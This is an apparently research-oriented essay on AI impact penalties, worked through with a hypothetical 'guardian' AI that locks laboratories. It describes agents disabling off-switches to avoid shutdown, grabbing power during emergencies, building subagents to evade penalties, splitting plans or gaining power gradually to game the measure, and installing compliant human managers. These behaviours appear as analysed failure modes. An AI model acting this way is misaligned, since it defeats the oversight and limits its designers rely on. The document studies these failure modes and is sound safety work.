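| Gains and losses | Stepwise inaction | Leaves it alone |
| Gains and losses, one step ahead | Stepwise inaction | Disables the switch |
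| Gains and losses | Starting state | Disables the switch |

Compared with being shut down, escaping is a gain, which a penalty on losses ignores.

The fifth row shows why the penalty must look far enough ahead. Suppose the only other goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, with γ at 0.996. The agent can attain 250 by disabling the switch now, or 249 by waiting one step and disabling it then. The measured gain from disabling it now is therefore only 1, although doing so saves the agent from a loss of about 250. This version left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and at that strength the agent also stopped finishing its tasks. The successful versions compared predictions nine steps ahead, which was enough to include the shutdown.

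The similar test by Krakovna and colleagues gave the same split under the inaction baseline. But with the starting-state baseline, the agent left the switch alone under all their penalties, contrary to the last row, probably because disabling it was irreversible. The pattern also failed to hold in another simulated world, where interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending its run. I would therefore treat these results as evidence about how the penalties work, not as a guarantee that an agent will accept shutdown.

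Krakovna and colleagues also note that penalizing gains can impede useful change more than penalizing losses does. If attackers cut the power to a guardian's computers, keeping them running would also count as a gain over doing nothing, so a penalty that makes the guardian let its owners switch it off also makes it let attackers do so.

### Power that must exist before the threat

The laboratory example has so far assumed that the guardian can already lock the doors. But someone has to install the sensors, arrange the access and build the equipment before a threat appears. The power a guardian holds between threats is its standing capability, and a penalty on power applies to this capability before any threat justifies it.

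Suppose that gaining remote access to every laboratory's locks has an impact of 40, and that a threat appears once every ten years (these numbers are also invented). At λ = 1, freezing the dangerous laboratory scores 80 and warning the authorities scores 29, so the access adds 51 per threat, or about 5 per year. A guardian that plans one year ahead will not accept a penalty of 40 for a gain of 5, but one that plans eight years ahead will, because its expected gain barely exceeds 40. If the baseline is a world where the guardian never acted, the penalty may recur every year, and then it outweighs the gain however far ahead the guardian plans.

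Once a threat appears, the access is worth acquiring immediately, because acquiring it and freezing the laboratory scores 80 − 40 = 40, which is still more than the warning scores. If there is time, the guardian takes control of every laboratory's locks during an emergency, when people are least able to check what it is doing. Otherwise, it can only send a warning.

An impact allowance that follows the current threat has the same effect. On an ordinary day, the expected harm from a threat appearing that day is about 0.03, so an allowance of half the stake permits no preparation.

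Turner has largely conceded this point, writing that AUP probably wouldn't let an AI secure the future single-handedly, because the AI would need power to stop hostile AIs early, and the penalty hinders well-meaning agents as much as dangerous ones. A more modest guardian still needs some power, so its designers have to decide how to limit that power.

### Penalizing acquisition or use

If the penalty applies only to acquiring power, the guardian has a reason not to stockpile it, but using the locks once it has them adds no penalty. In the example, closing every laboratory scores 99 − 40 = 59 and freezing only the dangerous one scores 90 − 40 = 50, so the guardian closes them all. AUP can come close to this design, because a guardian that can reopen the laboratories at any time loses little ability by closing them.

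The penalty for acquiring power may also be much smaller than the designers expect. V(nothing, g) assumes that the agent later pursues g as well as it can, including by acquiring whatever it needs. If the guardian could take control of the locks on any day, taking control today gains it almost nothing over waiting a day, so the penalty is small. Turner has raised the similar problem that confining a superintelligent AI to a box barely reduces what it could eventually achieve.

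Dividing the penalty by what the agent can already attain adds another loophole, because the agent can lower its penalty by gaining power gradually. Raising the total from 10 to 100 in one step incurs a penalty of 9λ, but raising it by 1 at a time incurs only about 2.3λ overall.

Turner later proposed a revision that divides the penalty by how much the AI would lose by doing nothing for one step, so that small gains still matter. The revision also measures the AI's ability to pursue its own goal instead of a set of arbitrary ones, because that ability is why it would want power. This makes sense for an AI that manufactures paperclips, but a guardian's own goal is to prevent catastrophes, so the revision would penalize the guardian for every sensor that made it better at preventing them.

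Designers could instead penalize only the use of power. The guardian can then prepare in advance, and it uses the locks with restraint because freezing one laboratory scores 80 and closing them all scores −1. But nothing limits how much power it holds. Suppose that controlling a city's electricity grid would raise the success rate of a freeze from 90% to 91%. The guardian would take control of the grid, because doing so carries no penalty, and then of anything else that might help slightly.

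The danger is that someone else may gain control of the guardian. Suppose the chance of that is 1% per decade, and a hijacker could do 100 units of harm with the locks alone but 20,000 with both the locks and the grid. Taking the grid then adds 199 units of expected harm per decade in return for a benefit of 1. The guardian will ignore this added harm unless its task reward counts its own hijacking as a catastrophe.

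"Use" is also difficult to define. A sensor is in use whenever it is on, so penalizing its use would leave the guardian blind between threats. But the locks can give the guardian influence even if they never close, because a laboratory that knows the guardian could shut it down may comply with any request.

### Capping the total

A cap on total power stops the stockpiling even if λ is far too low. Designers could set the cap high enough for the guardian to hold the locks but too low for it to hold the grid. The cap fails when a threat requires more power than it allows, and it does not stop the guardian from misusing the power it is allowed. The cap also requires measuring the guardian's total power, not just how much an action changes it. Researchers can calculate POWER in a small simulation, but the result depends on which goals they include in the average.

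*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) proposes EELMA, a method for estimating an agent's empowerment, or its influence over what happens next, without reference to any particular goal. The estimates correlated with task performance in a range of settings, but not all. High empowerment did not predict success in a simulated online shop, where success depended mainly on reasoning, or when one model moved around parts of a website unrelated to its task. The second failure matters less for a cap on an agent's power, which should count control whether or not it helps with the task.

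More seriously, EELMA does not capture indirect influence over other agents' beliefs, decisions and actions. A guardian that could persuade every government to close its laboratories might therefore stay well below its cap. Turner and colleagues objected in 2019 that empowerment depends too much on how designers encode the agent's actions. If designers cap empowerment, a change in the software interface could raise or lower the guardian's measured power without changing what it can do.

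Designers can avoid some of this by building the limit into the equipment. A guardian may need to be able to lock any one of 1,000 laboratories, but rarely more than one at once. If the system can lock only one laboratory at a time and unlocks it automatically after a week, the guardian can respond at any laboratory without being able to close them all. This limit is crude, and it would be too strict if the pathogen were in six laboratories. But nobody has to estimate the guardian's total power, and engineers can test the locks in advance.

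### Lending power for each operation

People could also keep the capability themselves and lend it to the guardian when a threat appears. The guardian then can't build up a stockpile between threats, and it can't start an operation without approval. The main drawback is delay. If the loan comes too late one time in five, the freeze's expected score falls from 80 to 64, which is still well above the warning's 29. For a release that takes minutes, the loan might almost always come too late.

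Lending reduces the guardian's measured power only if people would refuse most requests. V(s, g) includes whatever the guardian could obtain by asking, so if officials approve everything, the guardian is almost as powerful as if it controlled the locks itself. This seems right, because careless lenders provide little protection.

The loan of access also has to end. If the guardian must return the access itself, AUP penalizes the resulting loss of ability, which gives the guardian a reason to keep its access to the locks. If the access expires automatically, the baseline already includes that loss, and AUP penalizes any attempt to prolong the access as a gain in ability. The guardian is then in much the same position as the agents that left the off-switch alone.

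Of the four designs, lending seems best for drastic tools that a guardian rarely needs, while the guardian could keep sensors and milder tools permanently. However, lending leaves officials holding a dangerous capability, and a penalty on the guardian's own power would not stop them from misusing it or letting it fall into disrepair.

### A helper that the penalty does not count

An AI can also get around a limit on its own power by building something else that holds the power. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Stuart Armstrong demonstrates this with a robot in a grid world. The robot earns its reward when a blue button is pressed. The penalty depends on how well the robot could press a red button, which stands in for a dangerous ability. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the trick has four steps:

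1. The robot assembles a helper from parts lying nearby. It could still go straight to the red button as quickly as before, so there is no penalty.
2. It programs the helper to do nothing for two turns and then to act freely in pursuit of the robot's goal.
3. It switches the helper on. Because of the two idle turns, the helper can neither block the robot's way to the red button nor make the trip shorter. The robot's measured ability is unchanged.
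4. From then on, the robot does nothing. Its behaviour is identical to the baseline, so the penalty stays at zero whatever the helper does.

Looking further ahead does not necessarily help. If the predictions assume that the robot follows a particular policy, the robot can program the helper to preserve the robot's measured ability while it follows that policy, and to act freely once the robot departs from it. This strategy fails if the assumed policy is to do nothing, because the helper can't tell the prediction from what the robot is actually doing. But once the helper exists, the comparison works like the ordinary inaction baseline, which a helper can also exploit.

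Suppose the penalty under that baseline applies only to gains in the robot's measured ability. The robot has to take a long detour to avoid coming too close to the red button, but its helper can walk straight past the button without any penalty, because the robot itself is still far away. This works only if the helper doesn't take orders. If the robot could shout "go south!" and the helper obeyed, the robot could have the button pressed at once, and its measured ability would rise. Even with a helper that doesn't take orders, the penalty still limits pressing the button, since in some layouts that would change what the robot could achieve, but this limit is weaker than the intended one on being able to press it.

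A penalty on losing ability is harder to bypass. If the robot has to give its own legs to the helper, it can no longer reach the red button, so it incurs a penalty unless the helper will go there on its orders. In Naiff and Goel's summary, subagents can bypass a limit on gaining ability but not a limit on losing it.

When the penalty covers both, the robot needs a helper that it controls to the right degree. Armstrong compares this to carrying little cash but keeping a bank card to withdraw more. He expects a capable AI to manage this kind of balance even with many goals to consider, especially since it only has to reduce the penalty, not eliminate it. The robot may not even need a helper, because if it made itself unable to turn, it could walk past the red button without ever being able to press it.

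In the laboratory example, the guardian could build a separate system that controls every laboratory's locks and takes no orders from the guardian. The guardian's power would stay the same, as it would if people gave control of the locks to an accountable public agency. A measure of the guardian's power alone therefore cannot distinguish a sensible division of authority from an uncontrolled machine.

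### Repairs to the measure

The obvious fix is to add the helper's power to the guardian's, but designers would first have to define a helper. Armstrong asks how a helper differs from a boulder rolling past the red button. The boulder can't turn towards the button because of its momentum, and a simple helper can't because of its program. It makes little sense to ask what the boulder could achieve if it tried, and the same may be true of the helper.

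Turner hoped that measuring the AI's ability to pursue its own goal would solve the problem, since the measure would detect a helper that advanced the goal. Armstrong replied with an example in which the helper's behavior depends on when the AI finishes building it. If the AI finishes on time, the helper spends one turn restraining the AI and then pursues the goal. If the AI pauses and finishes a turn late, the helper starts on the goal at once. The expected result is the same in both cases, so the measure never shows a gain from building the helper rather than pausing. Turner basically agreed that an AI can undermine AUP by restricting its own future actions, though he expected a better design to solve this.

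Designers could add a penalty on actual changes to the world, whoever makes them. With an ordinary inaction baseline, this penalty would count the laboratory closures carried out by the helper, because the laboratories would have stayed open if the guardian had never built the helper. But that baseline also brings back offsetting.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes giving an AI five separate objectives in strict order of weight: deference to people, keeping the off-switch working, truthfulness, low impact as measured by a version of attainable utility preservation (AUP), and the task. Every agent the AI creates should inherit them. The weights ensure that an impact above a chosen minimum outweighs any possible difference in task reward. This prevents a large reward from justifying a large gain in power, but a guardian that followed the ranking strictly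 could not make an exception for a pandemic.

Nayebi's guarantee for agents that act over many steps also applies only if they discount the future steeply. The safety margin for low impact is at most α₄, the weight of that objective. The theorem requires the margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times a sum of weights greater than 4α₄, where γ is the discount factor. This is possible only if γ is below 1/9, which means a reward one step later counts for less than a ninth as much as a reward now. Such an agent has almost no reason to prepare for a threat. The bound on the probability of failure also multiplies the agent's errors by a factor that grows with the number of steps. With γ at 0.1, this factor is about 1.1 billion after ten steps.

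Inheritance covers only agents that the AI creates through a recognized "spawn" action, and an adversary could overwrite their values afterwards. Nayebi proves that no general test can determine, for every modified agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, but a helper could wait until the check is over before breaking them.

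Even if every copy of a guardian inherited its power limit perfectly, their total power would not be limited. Suppose a guardian that may hold 40 units of power makes nine copies of itself, each with the same limit. All ten can comply and still hold 400 units together. The limit would have to apply to the whole group, and designers would again need a way to tell which systems belong to it.

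## Irreversible defensive actions

Even a guardian with tightly limited power may have to choose between locking a laboratory and burning it down. If the alarm turns out to be false, people can undo the lockout the next morning, but not the fire. The usual reason to prefer reversible acts is that people can correct them once they know more. Economists worked out in the 1970s how much that preference is worth, and their argument also shows when it is worth nothing.

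### Why waiting has a value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when to build on wild land, given that building is permanent and nobody yet knows what the land will be worth. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, reduced the argument to two periods, with the uncertainty resolved at the start of the second.

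Suppose (with invented numbers) that building now earns 1 in the first period and 6 in the second, for a total of 7. Wild land earns nothing in the first period and is equally likely to turn out to be worth 10 or 0 in the second. Waiting is worth 8 on average, because the planner can keep the land wild if it proves to be worth 10, or build and earn 6 if it proves to be worth 0. A planner who uses only the wild land's average value of 5 would expect to build later anyway, value waiting at 6, and mistakenly build now.

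The difference between 8 and 6 is the option value:

option value = E[max(K, D)] − max(E[K], E[D])

K and D are the second-period values of keeping and developing the land, and E is the average over what people might learn. The option value is never negative, because choosing after seeing the facts can't be worse on average than choosing before. It also doesn't depend on risk aversion. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached the same conclusion when considering plans for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. Fisher concedes that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, replaced uncertain values with averages in this way.

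The OECD points out that the argument for waiting depends on a chance to learn, as well as on uncertainty and irreversibility. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whatever the planner decided. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, assumes instead that only an irreversible commitment, such as releasing genetically modified organisms, brings new information, and finds that the argument for waiting can then disappear.

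A guardian sits somewhere between these two cases. Waiting won't reveal whether a frozen laboratory was dangerous, because people behind locked doors can't show what they would have done, so someone has to go in and inspect it. Burning the building is worse in this respect too, because it destroys the evidence and the guardian never finds out how accurate its alarms are.

### Preparing for a goal that arrives later

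Similar reasoning lies behind the 2022 result by Turner and colleagues that an AI which will learn its true goal later should balance present reward against its future abilities. They compare such an AI to a driver without a passenger, who does well to wait where many likely customers are within easy reach. In their model a person reveals the true goal at some unknown moment. If the chance of this is p at every step, the AI does best until then by maximizing

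average reward − (p/(1 − p)) × (A(nothing) − A(now))

A is the most the AI could achieve from a given state, averaged over the goals it might turn out to have. A(now) is the value of A in the AI's actual state, and A(nothing) is its value in the state the AI would be in if it had done nothing.

The factor p/(1 − p) plays the same role as λ. If the AI expects correction after ten steps on average, p is 0.1 and the factor is 0.11. If it expects correction after a hundred steps, the factor is 0.01. The later the AI expects correction, the less it gains from keeping its options open. A guardian's preference for reversible acts therefore depends on the speed of human review, and it would give little weight to people's ability to lift a freeze if nobody will look at the freeze for ten years.

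Turner and colleagues tested the idea in two small grid worlds, one a version of Box. An agent trained with AUP and an ordinary agent each pursued the stated reward for ten steps and then received one of 1,000 random goals. In Box, the AUP agent did better on 78% of the goals. In the other world, where a person paced across the agent's path, it did better on only 49%, although its average score was slightly higher. Turner and colleagues are unsure why the results differ.

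The model also assumes that the AI's actions don't affect when the correction comes. But an outbreak could kill the people who would have made the correction, so a guardian that waits to keep its options open may never receive it.

### When reversibility is all or nothing

A simple way to make an AI prefer reversible acts is to reward it for being able to return to the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) object that the AI would then lose as much reward for breaking an egg as for setting the kitchen on fire, since it can't return to the starting state after either.

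The unreachability penalty had the same flaw in Box, where it was equal for both pushes. The agent earned 50 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each move, so with the penalty equal, it took the shorter route and left the box stuck. On a scale where 0 is the harmful route and 1 is the safe one, Krakovna and colleagues report a score of 0 with this penalty, the same as with no penalty, and close to 1 with relative reachability or attainable utility.

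The 2020 paper adds a puzzle in which the agent collects coins and boxes block its way. The coins vanish when collected, so the agent can't do the task and then return to the starting state. The agent rewarded for reversibility pushed the boxes against the walls, where they stayed. It caused two side effects in the version with two boxes and three in the version with three, the same as an agent without the reward. The reward stops having any effect after the first unavoidable irreversible step. In a room where the task required nothing irreversible, the same reward kept the agent from breaking a vase.

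Almost every defensive action has some permanent effect. Suppose freezing the laboratory kills a few cell cultures. An all-or-nothing penalty is then the same for freezing the laboratory as for burning it, so the guardian compares only how often each works. A graded measure such as relative reachability would penalize burning more, because burning makes more states unreachable.

### Freezing the laboratory or destroying it

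Letting the outbreak happen is irreversible too, so a guardian may risk a permanent loss whether it acts or stands by.

Environmental economists have studied this conflict. *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing* describes two sunk costs. Permanent damage to nature is a reason to act sooner, while money that a policy permanently commits is a reason to act later. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, recommends that regulators who know little about an irreversible harm pay for an option to prevent it later, but he warns that sometimes every course of action risks irreversible harm.

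In the laboratory example, freezing is such an option. To compare it with destruction, suppose (again with invented numbers) that freezing stops a real threat 90% of the time and costs 2 if the alarm is false, in interrupted research. Destroying the laboratory stops a real threat 95% of the time and costs 20 if the alarm is false. An outbreak costs 100, and for simplicity the loss of a laboratory that really was dangerous costs nothing. These are losses to people, separate from the impact scores used so far. If f is the chance that the alarm is false,

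expected loss from freezing = 10 × (1 − f) + 2 × f

expected loss from destroying = 5 × (1 − f) + 20 × f

Destruction is better only if f is below 5/23, or about 22%.

This comparison leaves out what people can learn during the freeze. Freezing fails five percentage points more often than destruction. Suppose that half of those extra failures happen late, for instance because an attacker breaks the locks after several days, and that an inspection before then reliably shows whether the threat is real. If it is, the guardian can still destroy the laboratory in time, so only 7.5% of real threats get through.

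| Chance of a false alarm (invented numbers) | Loss if frozen | Loss if frozen, inspected, then destroyed if dangerous | Loss if destroyed at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.6 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| 15% | 8.8 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| 20% | 8.4 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 4.8 | 12.5 |

The chance to inspect lowers the threshold for immediate destruction from 22% to about 12%. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, a guardian that ignored the option to inspect would burn the laboratory, which is the mistake Henry described. But a laboratory that has failed both of the independent tests described earlier has only an 11% probability of being harmless, and destroying it at once is slightly better than inspecting it first.

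Larger stakes weaken the preference for reversible acts much more. If the outbreak would do 10,000 units of harm, destruction's success rate, which is five percentage points higher, is worth an extra 500, and destruction beats a simple freeze unless more than 96% of alarms are false. With the inspection, the threshold is still 93%, so the guardian would burn nine harmless laboratories to deal with one dangerous one. Designers could add a penalty for irreversible acts, but it would have to grow with the stakes to matter. Better locks may be more useful, because if freezing worked 94.9% of the time, the threshold at the same stakes would fall to about 36% even without an inspection.

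### Holds that expire

A freeze becomes more harmful the longer it lasts. If it does 2 units of damage per week to a harmless laboratory, ten weeks do as much damage as burning the building. Anyone could still unlock the doors, but by then the staff may have found other jobs and the grants may have lapsed. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge a relevant gap in their measure. Discounted reachability accounts for the time needed to return to a state but not for other costs, so it treats a state one very expensive step away as easy to reach.

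One safeguard is a hold that expires after a week unless renewed, but this changes little if the guardian decides whether to renew it. At the original stakes, letting the hold lapse means a loss of about 90 if the laboratory is dangerous, and renewing it means a loss of 2 if it isn't. Renewal therefore looks worthwhile whenever the danger is more than about 2% likely, and a guardian reasoning one week at a time could keep a laboratory shut for years.

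Only evidence can end such a freeze. Suppose the laboratory is initially 50% likely to be dangerous, and a weekly search has a 50% chance of finding a pathogen if there is one. The probability of danger is still 3% after five empty searches but falls to 1.5% after six, which is low enough for the guardian to lift the freeze. If the laboratory was harmless, the six-week freeze causes a total loss of 12. If nobody searches, the probability stays at 50% and the freeze never ends. A good rule would therefore allow a renewal only after a completed search.

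At the higher stakes, the same calculation requires 13 empty searches. By then the reversible measure has done at least as much harm as the irreversible one. An automatic expiry would prevent this, but an attacker who knew the expiry date could wait for it.

### Plans with a built-in way to stop

A hold that expires applies to an act that the guardian has already completed. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Abortable plans*, considers how to stop a plan partway through. If an AI paints a car using the self-copying machines described earlier, a shutdown button stops the AI but may not stop the machines. In an abortable plan, the AI builds the machines so that an abort instruction makes them and all their copies destroy themselves. At every point in the plan, the combined impact of the steps already taken and the abort must be minimal.

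A guardian would need something similar if it disabled the laboratory's equipment with software that spread through the network. Switching off the guardian would leave the software running, so every copy should be able to restore the old settings and delete itself on a signal. The signal would restore a freezer's settings but not the samples that had thawed in it. The guardian should therefore leave the freezers alone from the start. Perhaps the main benefit of the requirement is that it affects how the guardian plans, before anyone has to press the button.

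Stopping halfway can also be more dangerous than finishing or never starting. If the guardian is moving the pathogen to a secure store, an immediate halt leaves it in a van by the roadside. To abort safely, the guardian would have to keep acting until the van reached the store or returned to where it started. An attacker who learned the abort signal could use it to undo the defence.

More basically, aborting a rescue brings the threat back. Once the guardian has destroyed the last vial, it can no longer restore the world to how it would have been without the guardian, and nobody would want it to. Designers would probably have to require that a plan stay abortable only up to a chosen point, such as the moment an inspection confirms the danger.

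### How an agent finds out what it can undo

All of this assumes that the guardian can tell which acts are reversible. The agents in the 2018 experiments began by assuming that no state could be reached from any other, and revised this as they saw one state lead to another. That is cautious, but an agent that has just entered an unfamiliar state knows of no way out of it. The measure therefore gives the same penalty to every act with an unfamiliar result, however harmful, and the all-or-nothing problem returns for acts that nobody has tried. An agent in a grid world can improve its estimates over thousands of episodes, but a guardian can't practice destructive acts such as burning down a laboratory.

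A neural network can generalize from the states it has seen, but the one Krakovna and colleagues used to approximate their future-task bonus was not very reliable. In Box, the agent using it caused 0.22 side effects per episode, compared with 1 for an agent without the bonus. In the coin puzzle, it caused 0.53 instead of 2 with two boxes and 1.04 instead of 3 with three, so it avoided a smaller share of side effects as the number of boxes grew.

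miclchen's blog post *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?* suggests changing the tools that AI agents use in software, so that the agents have fewer irreversible actions to recognize. (An API is an interface through which one program gives commands to another.) The tools would turn emails into drafts and move deleted files to a trash folder, and a person or another AI would review the result. This suits office work, where an hour's delay rarely matters. But a guardian's warning has no effect while it is still a draft, so this method, like a ladder of escalating steps, works poorly against fast threats. For a guardian, the equivalent of the trash folder would be a safe for confiscated vials. Storing the vials keeps a mistaken seizure reversible, but it also preserves the pathogen, which someone could steal.

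### Deaths, lost trust and published information

Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, notes that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time doesn't run backwards, and separates two meanings of the word. One is the loss of flexibility, which option value measures. The other is that some losses are different in kind, or even unique. A designer who ranks every loss on one scale, from easy to undo to impossible to undo, captures only the first meaning.

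With relative reachability, where a loss falls on the scale also depends heavily on the discount factor. At 0.99 per day, a laboratory that takes three years to rebuild counts as almost completely unreachable, so losing it scores nearly the same as a death. The laboratory loses only about a tenth of its reachability if the factor is 0.9999. A death scores the maximum in both cases, and so do a million deaths if the scale measures only how hard a loss is to undo. Designers would need a second number for how bad the loss is while it lasts, which has to come from a judgement about what matters to people.

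The two numbers can differ widely when the guardian publishes information. Suppose it publishes the pathogen's genome so that hospitals can develop tests. Publication can't be undone, and the guardian could still publish later, so option value is a reason to hold back if the hospitals can wait. But the harm from publishing may shrink over time, since the genome is much less useful to an attacker once a vaccine exists.

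A loss of trust is hard to classify as reversible or irreversible for a different reason. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, counts a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore what was there before, or if the available remedies are inadequate, and adds that outsiders may never know whether they are adequate. A guardian that has burnt down a harmless laboratory could apologize, pay for the building and publish its records, and still not know whether officials would act on its next warning.

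That uncertainty can change the choice between freezing and destroying. Suppose the mistake lowers the success rate of later warnings from 30% to 20%. The expected harm then rises by 10 for each later threat of the original size that the guardian can only warn about. Three such threats would raise the harm from destroying a harmless laboratory from 20 to 50. If a needless freeze did not damage trust in the same way, destruction would be better than a simple freeze only when the chance of a false alarm was below about 9%, instead of 22%.

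## One decisive intervention or many small ones

The comparison between freezing a laboratory and destroying it involved at most a few threats. A guardian with a lasting mandate would face a long series of them. It could make a small intervention each time, or a single large one that ends the series. An impact penalty may favour either option, depending on how it adds up impacts over time, and changing λ will not always change which one it favours.

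Suppose a new threat appears in the laboratory example every year, forever, each time at a different laboratory. The guardian can freeze the dangerous laboratory for a year each time, with an impact of 10 per freeze, or permanently close every such laboratory in the first year, with an impact of 100 (these numbers are again invented). Each freeze ends on schedule without adding impact. Both responses stop every release, and the penalty does not count the averted outbreaks. The guardian discounts the future by a yearly factor γ, so at γ = 0.9 a penalty of 10 next year counts as much as a penalty of 9 now.

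### Three ways to add up the penalty

If the penalty counts each act once, at the time of the act, the yearly freezes add up to

10 + 10γ + 10γ² + … = 10/(1 − γ)

The table compares this with two other forms of penalty.

| What the penalty counts (invented numbers) | Yearly freezes | Permanent closure | Closure has the lower penalty when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each act once | 10/(1 − γ) | 100 | γ is above 0.9 |
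| Each act once, with its impact squared | 100/(1 − γ) | 10,000 | γ is above 0.99 |
| The difference from an untouched world, every year | 10/(1 − γ) | 100/(1 − γ) | never |

When each act counts once and γ is 0.9, the endless series of freezes carries the same penalty as ten freezes today, which equals the penalty for the closure. At γ = 0.95 the series carries the same penalty as twenty, so the guardian halves its total penalty by closing every laboratory instead. Raising γ gives the future more weight and so increases the guardian's incentive to choose the drastic act.

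With squaring, one closure has the same penalty as a hundred freezes instead of ten, so the guardian chooses the closure only if the future has ten times as much weight as before. If the penalty recurs every year, γ no longer affects the choice. Each year, the freezes leave one laboratory shut and the closure leaves all of them shut, so the closure always has ten times the penalty.

λ can't change these results, because it multiplies both sides. It matters again if the freeze works 90% of the time and the closure 99%, as in the original example. The closure then earns 9 more each year. At λ = 1, a guardian whose penalty counts each act once prefers the closure when γ is above 0.81. If the penalty recurs every year, the guardian prefers the closure only when λ is below 0.1, the same boundary as for a single threat.

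How often threats appear, and whether they keep appearing, matters just as much. If one appears every ten years on average, the freezes add up to a tenth of the penalty, and the threshold for the closure rises from 0.9 to 0.99 when each act counts once. The threats may also stop, for instance because someone develops a vaccine. If the chance of that is above 10% each year, the freezes have the lower expected penalty even for a guardian that doesn't discount the future.

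### How long an act counts

Roughly, the stepwise inaction baseline counts each change once, while the ordinary inaction baseline counts a difference for as long as it lasts. A comment on *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*, one of Turner's early posts, describes the single penalty as an advantage, but counting a change only once also means that a permanent closure incurs only a small penalty.

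The stepwise penalty can again account for how long an act's effects last if it includes predictions of the future. Krakovna and colleagues take a weighted average of the predicted difference over all future steps, where each weight is γ times the one before and the weights add up to 1. The first year has a weight of 1 − γ, so a one-year freeze counts as 10 × (1 − γ), while the closure counts as the full 100. The endless series of freezes then adds up to 10, so the closure again has ten times the penalty.

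Turner and colleagues compared the two predictions at a single later step in their AUP experiments. If the freeze has ended by that step, it adds nothing to the penalty, and a guardian could freeze a laboratory every year without ever being penalized. An earlier version of AUP, in *Towards a New Impact Measure* (Turner, 2018), avoids this by using the larger of the immediate and the long-term effect, so changes that fade before the end of the plan still count. In the example, the freeze counts as 10 again and the closure as 100, which restores the threshold of 0.9. The choice of which steps to compare can therefore determine whether the guardian closes every laboratory.

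### Splitting a plan, and going past the cap

Squaring gives the guardian a reason to split up drastic acts, which weakens the protection it seems to offer against them. If the guardian closes the laboratories in ten steps with an impact of 10 each, the squared penalty is 1,000 instead of 10,000. With a hundred steps of 1, it is 100. If the guardian also splits each freeze into steps of 1, squaring makes no difference and the threshold falls back to 0.9.

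A penalty that ignores impacts below some minimum is even easier to evade, because small enough steps add nothing to the penalty. A learned measure can fail in the same way even if no one sets a minimum, because small changes are harder for it to detect.

*Towards a New Impact Measure* argues that when the penalty is a plain sum of absolute differences, an AI cannot lower it by splitting a plan into smaller steps. By the triangle inequality, the distance from A to C is never greater than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C, so splitting either raises the total penalty or leaves it unchanged. This protection disappears if designers square each difference or divide it by what the AI can already attain, which is the loophole that rewarded gaining power gradually.

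People can lose sight of a large plan in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes situations that lead people to make a series of decisions that serve their larger, ongoing concerns very badly. Officials who accept one freeze a year may never consider whether they want permanent supervision.

Capping the penalty for a single act has the opposite effect from squaring it, because a cap rewards doing more at once. With a cap of 50, the closure has a penalty of 50, which is lower than the total for the series of freezes when γ is above 0.8. With a cap of 10, the closure has the same penalty as the first freeze alone, so it has the lower total at any γ above zero. Even a penalty that recurs every year is then the same for one frozen laboratory as for a worldwide closure. Once the guardian has to exceed the cap, it does best to take at once every drastic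 step it might ever want. The unreachability measure has such a cap built in.

### Making the world easier to keep still

A guardian that expects to be penalized for its impact for years may first change the world so that its later acts have less impact. In one thought experiment, an AI has to paint cars over several rounds, and every act disturbs the weather. In the first round, it sets up a weather-control system so that its later painting has less impact.

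A guardian could do something similar to people. Suppose most of a freeze's impact comes from their reactions, such as staff protesting and research moving abroad. For a single impact of 40, the guardian could put compliant managers in charge of every laboratory, after which each freeze would have an impact of only 2. If each act counts once, this plan adds up to

40 + 2/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.9, the plan's total penalty is 60, compared with 100 for either ordinary freezes or the closure. The plan has the lowest penalty of the three for any γ between 0.8 and about 0.97.

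A penalty that recurs every year would discourage this, because the new managers would add 40 each year. But it also gives the guardian another reason to keep the world from changing. Suppose one freeze sets off consequences that widen the gap between the real world and the untouched one by 1 every year. At γ = 0.95, the growing gap adds 380 to the penalty, far more than the freeze itself. The guardian then gains from any measure that stops the gap from growing and adds a smaller penalty, even if it has to control what people do in the reopened laboratory. *Towards a New Impact Measure* raises this objection to relative reachability with an inaction baseline. Turner compares the two worlds to lines that aren't parallel and expects the AI to become extremely clingy.

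The stepwise baseline updates the comparison world to include the effects of the agent's past actions, but this can discourage the agent from ending an ongoing arrangement. The agent on its way to the shop left the door open for the same reason. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) adds the example of a car that has accelerated towards a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. Driving on is by then the default, so hitting the pedestrian adds no penalty, while stopping probably would.

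A guardian could install a system that freezes a suspicious laboratory every year without further orders. The guardian would incur the penalty for all the predicted freezes when it installed the system. Afterwards, the penalty would give the guardian no reason to cancel a freeze, even a mistaken one.

The guardian may also try to restrict itself. In *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, Armstrong argues that an AI with the stepwise baseline would give up reward now to limit its own later choices. He objects that the environment could exploit this to take reward from the AI without giving anything in return. A guardian that limits its later choices could also give up tools it will need in the next emergency.

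### Charging whole plans

Designers could apply a single penalty to the entire plan at the start. To keep this practical, Vika suggests picking a random number of steps, simulating both the plan and inaction for that many steps, and comparing the results. In the example, one laboratory would be shut under the freezes and all of them under the closure, whichever year the designers picked. The penalties would be 10 for the freezes and 100 for the closure at any γ, and splitting the closure into steps wouldn't reduce its penalty.

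Penalizing a whole plan at once requires a complete model of how the world responds to the AI, whereas the stepwise method mainly requires predictions of what happens when the AI does nothing. A guardian would also have to plan for threats that don't exist yet. It could adopt a general policy, such as freezing whichever laboratory becomes dangerous, but the penalty would then depend on a forecast of how often that will happen.

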